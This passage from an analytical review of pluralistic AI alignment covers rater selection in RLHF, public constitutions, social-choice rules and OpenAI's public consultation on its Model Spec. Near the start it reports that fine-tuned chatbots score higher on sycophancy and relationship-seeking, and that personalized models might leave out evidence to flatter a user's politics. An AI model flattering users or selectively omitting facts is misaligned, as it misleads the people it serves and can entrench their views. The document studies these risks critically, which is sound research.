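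People's broader preferences seem more stable. PRISM-X showed participants the descriptions of their ideal AI that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This probably overstates stability, since it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 46.8% edited the description when given the chance, though the edits were small on average. A developer could therefore personalize only features, such as length or level of detail, on which a person chooses consistently across many prompts, and use pooled preferences for the rest. People may also find it more acceptable to be asked for their preferences than to have them inferred. On average, participants rated the acceptability of methods based on their stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological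 traits.

A second worry is that a chatbot trained to please someone will flatter them. In PRISM-X, an AI grader scored the fine-tuned versions 0.50 points higher than the others on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). They also scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, such as presenting themselves as a friend. People gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. With response length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. But the fine-tuned group includes both personal and pooled versions, so its higher scores show a problem with training on short-term preferences in general, which removing the personal embeddings would not solve.

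Personalization could make the problem worse by showing the model which opinions to flatter. If a user's past choices favor one political party, a model that predicts their preferences well may learn to leave out evidence against that party. Over months, this could entrench the user's views. PRISM-X cannot show whether this happens, because the experiment lasted 52 minutes on average and did not measure changes in opinion. Developers can reduce the risk by personalizing tone and detail while keeping factual claims the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues likewise suggest that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. But the line between detail and factual claims is not always clear, because changing the level of detail can change which facts are mentioned and therefore what a reader believes.

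## Whose preferences trained models reflect

A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers will suit some people better than others. Whom it suits depends partly on how developers hire raters, write their guidelines, select the prompts and responses they see, and combine their labels. It also depends on the pretrained model developers start from, which has already learned from the writing of people who weren't raters.

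### What developers disclose about raters

The most detailed disclosures about raters come from early projects. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave its raters an optional, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. The 21 who answered varied in age, nationality and education, but were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI later found InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Most of these contractors spoke English, and nearly all the data was in English.

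Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors partly for their ability to recognize and respond to sensitive prompts and partly for how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Hiring for agreement can let researchers' tastes influence the labels even if the researchers label nothing themselves. Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other half agree 60% of the time. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 test pairs, about 86% of those who pass will share the researchers' tastes. But OpenAI's test came with detailed instructions, so it may have measured how well applicants followed them more than what the applicants liked.

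Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. It explained that the crowdworkers for its HH-RLHF dataset largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*).

Much less is public about the raters behind newer models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* noted that OpenAI disclosed few details, though ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024. That figure does not show whose feedback OpenAI used for training. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report that companies still disclose little about how they align their models. Outsiders therefore mostly have to study public datasets and the models' behavior.

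### Discretion in applying guidelines

Developers can influence labels through guidelines, but raters still have to interpret those guidelines. Suppose a user says they are tired and can't sleep. A rater who puts accuracy first may reasonably prefer a response that lists possible illnesses, while one who wants to reduce anxiety may just as reasonably prefer a reassuring response.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict in this way. They used 21 principles that the organizers of an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had supplied to start a public discussion of how a chatbot should behave. They took the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each principle, if either did. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored opposite responses. In the rest, either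 all the principles that favored a response favored the same one, or no principle favored either.

Human raters chose against the principles on 28.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs where the principles did not conflict, and on 14.4% of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF raters worked from their own intuitions and never saw this list of principles. Buyl and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as cases of misreading or ignoring the text, but neither description fits those raters well. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles required. Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the rest, since two raters in early RLHF projects often disagreed on about 30% of pairs.

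When principles conflicted, the researchers recorded which one the human label supported. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these results into a priority for each principle.

In HH-RLHF, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The lowest were being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect when raters are looking for the less harmful response.

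The researchers calculated the same priorities for several models. The table shows the share of principle pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from the human labels. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
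| Mistral after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not seem to. This difference may be due more to the test than to the training, because the researchers asked each language model which response was better and did not examine the responses it wrote. Llama 3 went against unanimous principles on 67% of HH-RLHF pairs, which is worse than chance, so it was probably just bad at comparing responses.

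More precise guidelines would help only if people agreed on what the words meant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed 1,500 descriptions of an ideal AI written by PRISM participants. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the descriptions, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. But some participants used truthfulness to mean claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. A rater told to prefer the more truthful response would have to choose among these meanings. The percentages are approximate, because two people coding the same descriptions reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49), and participants, who wrote 40 words on average, probably left out some things they wanted.

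### Prompts, responses and combined labels

Raters can express a preference only if the responses they see differ in the relevant way. Even then, a reward model may learn something other than the rater's reason. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on many subsets of PRISM and checked how well they predicted people's choices on pairs inside and outside the training data. The models' performance depended most on which of PRISM's 21 chatbots had written each response.

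The reward models gave higher scores to responses in the style of popular chatbots. These scores usually matched people's preferences, but they failed on unseen pairs when someone preferred a response from an unpopular chatbot. People with unusual tastes would therefore have less influence on the scores, even if every label counted equally in training. The reward models had only about a billion parameters, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with a larger one.

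Combining labels can also hide support for a response. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's date of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A method that keeps only the more popular answer would discard the other. In their study, the third response listed was the single winner on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of raters accepted it on 73. With three raters per prompt, ties were probably common, so the number of wins depends heavily on how the researchers broke them.

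### Experiments that change the raters

If models are trained the same way but on different people's ratings, differences between the models should show how much the choice of raters matters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. The participants included 549 women and 510 men, 748 White and 138 Black people, and 587 people on the liberal side and 208 on the conservative side. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

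The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is a difference in odds, so if 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating a response as emotionally aware, so if 40% of White participants gave that rating, about 49% of Black participants would.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1:

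| Raters compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The choice of raters therefore had a measurable but small effect. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. Agreement on toxicity among raters within each group was also low, with Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) ranging from 0.33 to 0.44.

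A higher score from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the trained models, does not mean that a model served people better. Black participants were more likely to call responses emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. Their ratings may have separated good responses from bad ones less sharply, or these participants may have judged emotional awareness by different standards than GPT-4o-mini. The judge agreed with human experts about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but the participants did not rate the trained models.

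Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled the ratings. Reducing the five-point toxicity scale to three points shrank the drop in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.225, and reducing it to two shrank the drop to 0.198. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data. The way they combined different people's ratings mattered more:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
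|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that preserving disagreement made training about 53% more effective than majority voting. But keeping every rating provided about three times as many training examples, and keeping only the responses with unanimous ratings left roughly 15% of them. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both produce one rating per response. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average does not show who disagreed. The advantage may therefore come from keeping information about how toxic people found a response, rather than from preserving minority views.

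PRISM's model rankings differ by region, which suggests that the choice of participants also affects which existing model looks best. However, chance may explain part of the differences.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Reward models trained on identical labels can still have different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For reward models built on Google's Gemma, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring answers concerned relationships, such as "love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For those built on Meta's Llama, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement or freedom.

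The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models. They then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings, to test whether human labels could remove it. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Making the two final reward models similar on these words took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, far more than the 10,461 in MultiPref or the 40,000 or so in HelpSteer3-Preference. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

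One-word answers to unusual questions are a narrow test. The controlled experiments also used models with only two or three billion parameters, but the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models tended to grow with size, so larger models may not solve the problem. The pretrained model can also influence a chatbot in two ways, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point and the reward model carries over biases from its own pretraining.

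### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared finished models with the public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, whereas the studies discussed so far examine individual steps in training. They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, along with answers from 60 demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer.

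Their alignment score measures how closely a model's probabilities match a group's answers:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answers, and W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer, "a fair amount", has a distance of 1 and an alignment of 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" has a distance of 3 and an alignment of 0.

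On most topics, the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Compared with models that had only been pretrained, those trained on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores by political ideology show what this shift involved:

| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
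|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 j1-grande | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, with feedback | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI davinci | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, with feedback | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

OpenAI's feedback-trained model matched every group less well than davinci did. It appears more liberal because its match with conservatives fell further than its match with liberals. The companies published incomplete descriptions of the models, so the models may have differed in more than feedback. Their political lean varied by topic, and even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

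Newer models tend to match people's survey answers better. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with survey answers from many countries. GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, had the highest average score, 0.862, while older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower. Every model's score still differed significantly between countries.

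*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the method to seven open reward models by converting their scores for each answer into probabilities. The order of demographic groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people in the American South with less formal education. This is almost the reverse of Santurkar and colleagues' finding that feedback favored educated people. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective did not remove these differences.

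### Why a close match is weak evidence

Part of this conflict may come from the alignment score, which favors models that spread their probabilities widely. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that answers at random scores 0.9. The random model would also score 0.9 with a group that splits 40 to 60, although it has learned nothing about either group. This may explain part of the drop for text-davinci-003, which gave almost all the probability to one answer on some questions, including more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden.

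For reward models, the alignment score also depends on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. If a reward model scores one answer one point above another, Elle's method gives the first answer a probability of 73%. Doubling both rewards raises this to 88% without changing which answer scores higher. For a group that splits 70 to 30 in favor of the first answer, the alignment would fall from 0.97 to 0.82. Differences between reward models may therefore partly reflect the scale of their scores. If most reward models spread their probabilities widely, they would also tend to match the same groups, those whose members are most evenly divided.

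Question format can also affect the results. Elle cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) showing that language models can refuse survey questions or answer them inconsistently when the prompt changes. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable models' answers are. Santurkar and colleagues' results changed little when they varied the prompt template and the order of the answers, but they only used multiple-choice questions. Users usually ask open questions, and a model that picks "strongly support" from a list may give a balanced summary when someone asks for advice. People's survey answers can also shift with the wording, so the human answers used for comparison aren't fixed either.

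A model could match a group's opinions perfectly and still serve its members badly. Someone who supports stricter gun laws may want a chatbot to explain both sides, or may only want help with a spreadsheet. PRISM's participants rated factuality and helpfulness far above agreement with their values. Asking members of a group to rate responses to their own questions, as PRISM did, shows more directly whether a model serves them.

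## Whose preferences should count

Whether a model should suit everyone equally well depends partly on the role of its raters. A company can reasonably hire raters who share its views if their job is to apply its standards, but not if their job is to represent the public. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind.

### Three roles for raters

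In what Coyne calls the extension model, raters apply the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time to consider. Raters should answer as the developers would, and the developers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues took this view of InstructGPT when they wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. On this view, disagreement between raters is a mistake that better instructions or training should reduce.

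Critics can object that this lets a few people decide how a widely used system treats everyone, and Coyne acknowledges this risk. He defends the approach by noting that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products respond, and that someone has to be accountable for the harm a model causes. This defense is fairly convincing for tone of voice but weaker for political subjects, where a company's choices affect many people who had no say in them.

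In the evidence model, raters give developers information the developers lack, so whom to ask depends on what the developers want to learn. Experts are the best source on whether a drug dose is correct, while a representative sample is the usual way to find out what a community considers offensive.

Pooling labels can provide strong evidence about facts. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a false answer sounds convincing, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. More raters also won't help if all of them overlook a harm they have never experienced. For judgments of harm, Coyne therefore considers a wide range of raters more important than one that mirrors the population.

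One objection to the evidence model, suggested by Ghafouri and colleagues' work, is that raters may have no view to report. If raters are guessing, a representative sample of them gives only a precise estimate of their guesses. Developers could screen out inconsistent raters first, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, though this might make the sample less representative.

Under the authority model, raters have the right to decide how the AI should behave because of who they are, much as a legislature has the right to make laws. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowdworker has this authority. The raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers must agree to follow their decisions. Low agreement between raters then doesn't indicate bad labels, because a representative group can be expected to disagree.

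Developers write the questions, choose how to combine the answers and pay the raters, so the raters may have little authority. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. The comparison holds only if the developers stay out of the raters' decisions too. People also accept majority decisions more easily when they expect to win some of the other votes, so a minority that loses every time has less reason to go along with the result.

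Coyne recommends different roles for different tasks:

| Role of raters | Who should rate | What disagreement means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developers' judgment | People likely to judge as the developers would | Some raters have misapplied the standard | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Some raters are wrong | Is this medication dose correct? |
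| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | The group needs a fair way to decide | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? |

The election example is debatable. Coyne acknowledges that the question has a factual answer but thinks the public should have a say in whether the model gives it. If the public voted for refusal, users couldn't get a plain fact from the model.

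Some of these roles conflict. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its researchers can't present the remaining ones as the voice of the public. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independence while keeping control, so that blame for harmful responses seems to fall partly on others. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction left unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or their community's. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement among raters, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect them.

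Using different raters for different tasks doesn't settle how much each task should count. If a public panel wants more caution and the company wants more helpfulness, someone has to weigh the two. Coyne says developers can again ask whether the decision should rest on their own judgment, on evidence or on public authority. Asking this clarifies the choice, but someone still has to make it.

### The case for explicit social choice

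In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose deliberately who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. RLHF already combines conflicting preferences, but in a way that is hard to see. The researchers expect that choosing deliberately would make the system fairer, bring in considerations that a narrow group would miss, and win wider acceptance.

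Developers could select panels the way organizers select citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Other people would have to speak for small children and animals.

The Borda count, majority rule and other reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

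Voting can also produce collective judgments that contradict each other. Suppose a model should refuse a request if, and only if, it is dangerous and the information is hard to find elsewhere:

| | Dangerous? | Hard to find elsewhere? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for refusing and still votes against refusal. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory provides tools for preventing such problems. A developer could, for instance, decide beforehand to have raters vote only on the reasons or only on the verdict. In this example, voting on the reasons leads to refusal and voting on the verdict leads to an answer. Social choice theory can't make the choice between them neutral, but an explicit rule at least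 lets people see that choice and object to it.

### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that alignment should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Preferences come from people's values and reasons, and they can be incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers may not yet prefer either, and an assistant that treated one as better could steer them toward it. Preferences also change, and people with few options may learn to want little. An assistant that aims only to satisfy someone's current preferences might change those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

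A popular preference does not show what a model should do. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about what users would enjoy, but they don't account for the claims of the stories' writers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF raters typically judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not what they would want as users. The raters' labels are therefore already evidence about a standard, and the researchers propose aligning AI systems with that standard. Under this proposal, a chatbot should act as a good assistant would by admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, informing hard choices without making them, and refusing to harm others on the person's behalf. A self-driving car needs different standards, such as the rules of the road.

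The people affected would negotiate the standards for each role and would have to be able to justify them to one another. Some people could have more say than they would in a vote. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and developers might choose raters from the groups most exposed to a particular harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if the affected people don't reach an agreement, developers could use norms that those people would accept in a negotiation. Groups could also run separate systems when these hardly affect anyone else. The researchers think it is easier to agree on a few norms than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. That seems plausible, but hypothetical agreement is a weak safeguard because it gives a great deal of power to whoever predicts what people would accept. Separate systems don't help with the hardest cases, in which one group's system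 harms another group. Vetoes can also reward people for exaggerating their objections, as MaxMin-RLHF can.

### One model for everyone

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite Varshney's argument that developers of a single model present their own values as universal and impose them on a global audience. A fairer voting rule only partly addresses this, because one model can accommodate only a limited range of values. In the descriptions of an ideal AI that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed, some people asked for guardrails and others rejected them, so no single default will satisfy both groups.

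But a model can also depart from its default. Participants often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Personalization could accommodate many of these differences, though the company would still decide what users can change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a variety of AI systems, each with norms suited to its use. They fear that a single system meant to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would more likely end in "a tyranny of creator values".

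### A constitution from the American public

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and developers use these judgments in training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organizes public assemblies on AI, asked Americans to help write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

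The 1,002 participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They were representative of US adults in age, gender, income and region, but the organizers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in earlier trials had given confused answers. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have left out a large share of the public.

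Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organizers removed those they considered duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275. Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Statements needed a score of about 0.723, or roughly 85% agreement if both groups supported them equally. This was much stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one would score 0.665 and fail, even though about 86% of participants agreed with it. The cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain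 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. If Polis had found five groups, the same cutoff would have required about 94% agreement in each.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post on the project, lists some of the rejected statements. Few people agreed that AI should have emotion. The groups disagreed over whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so the constitution included neither statement. Requiring consensus kept either group from imposing its view on the other, but it also meant the constitution gave no guidance on how to weigh individual rights against the common good.

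The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution was slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of one test, including disability.

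The public influenced only the list of principles. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologizing for harmful responses they had supposedly given before. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. The public did not vote on that change, though it had an obvious effect on the models' behavior. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, so some of the public's principles may rarely have applied.

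Anthropic later ran a larger survey about AI in general, asking nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears. According to Anthropic (2026), 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared job losses. A company may use such answers to set its priorities, but they don't show how a chatbot should respond to a particular request.

### OpenAI's public consultation

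The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, each ranked four responses per prompt for between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed with them most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the document. OpenAI acknowledges that other models might interpret it differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this model.

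Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, OpenAI clarified a rule that allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows content written for a broad audience, including content about a particular politician or party, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics.

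Many participants favored allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this eventually, but postponed doing so until it had developed better safeguards.

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants as a source of evidence, because it kept the final decision. It did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they wanted. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's weaknesses, since people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated steps. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

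### Keeping safety limits out of a vote

OpenAI's treatment of political content shows why a developer might not put safety limits to a vote. A message tailored to one voter may look harmless, but sending millions of them is dangerous. Participants considered each prompt on its own, so they could not see that danger. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect its highest-level rules.

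If a model helps a user harm someone else, neither that user's approval nor the approval of most other users makes this acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think a good assistant should serve its user only within limits that protect others.

People disagree about where these limits should be. A company could also call a rule a safety limit when it mainly protects its reputation or business. Coyne's distinctions suggest one way to divide the decision. Experts could estimate how much harm a rule would prevent, and a representative panel could decide how much restriction that benefit justifies. The company could still refuse to go below a minimum standard, but it would have to explain which risk justified the refusal.

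### Disagreement over wording and application

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that written principles are easier to inspect and debate than thousands of crowdworkers' choices. But people can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a consultation in which participants from several countries agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the AI's output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization.

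OpenAI's political rule was similarly ambiguous, because "general" could describe either the audience or the subject. Someone who thought the rule covered only general subjects might have rejected a speech supporting a named candidate. The revision removed that ambiguity, but raters and models still have to decide when a message exploits someone's characteristics.

Clear principles can also conflict when applied. The American public's constitution favored information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and responses that least endorse misinformation. These principles can conflict when someone asks whether the moon landing was faked. The model trained on the public's constitution explained why the evidence shows that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer. On political questions, however, the public model was more likely to decline.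 Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity explains both results, but they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles and did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

More specific principles leave less to interpretation, but they also reveal more disagreement. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers used criteria that participants in the 2025 consultation had rated or written for individual prompts. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued for it. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral, nonjudgmental tone.

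The researchers made two versions of the dataset. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager's request, it keeps the criteria that call for challenging sexist stereotypes and warning about the legal risks, but omits the moral objection and the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often favors the dominant views among participants.

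Even the full version requires a rule for combining ratings. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, and its weight in a response's score is

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 has the same weight, since nobody else rated the criteria that participants wrote themselves. The formula therefore gives considerable influence to one person with a strong opinion. Another formula would favor different responses, even with the same criteria.

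The researchers tested both versions on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The criteria correctly predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time. They matched the order of two responses in the group's combined ranking 75% to 76% of the time. Written criteria can summarize a group's preferences fairly well and still often fail to predict an individual member's.
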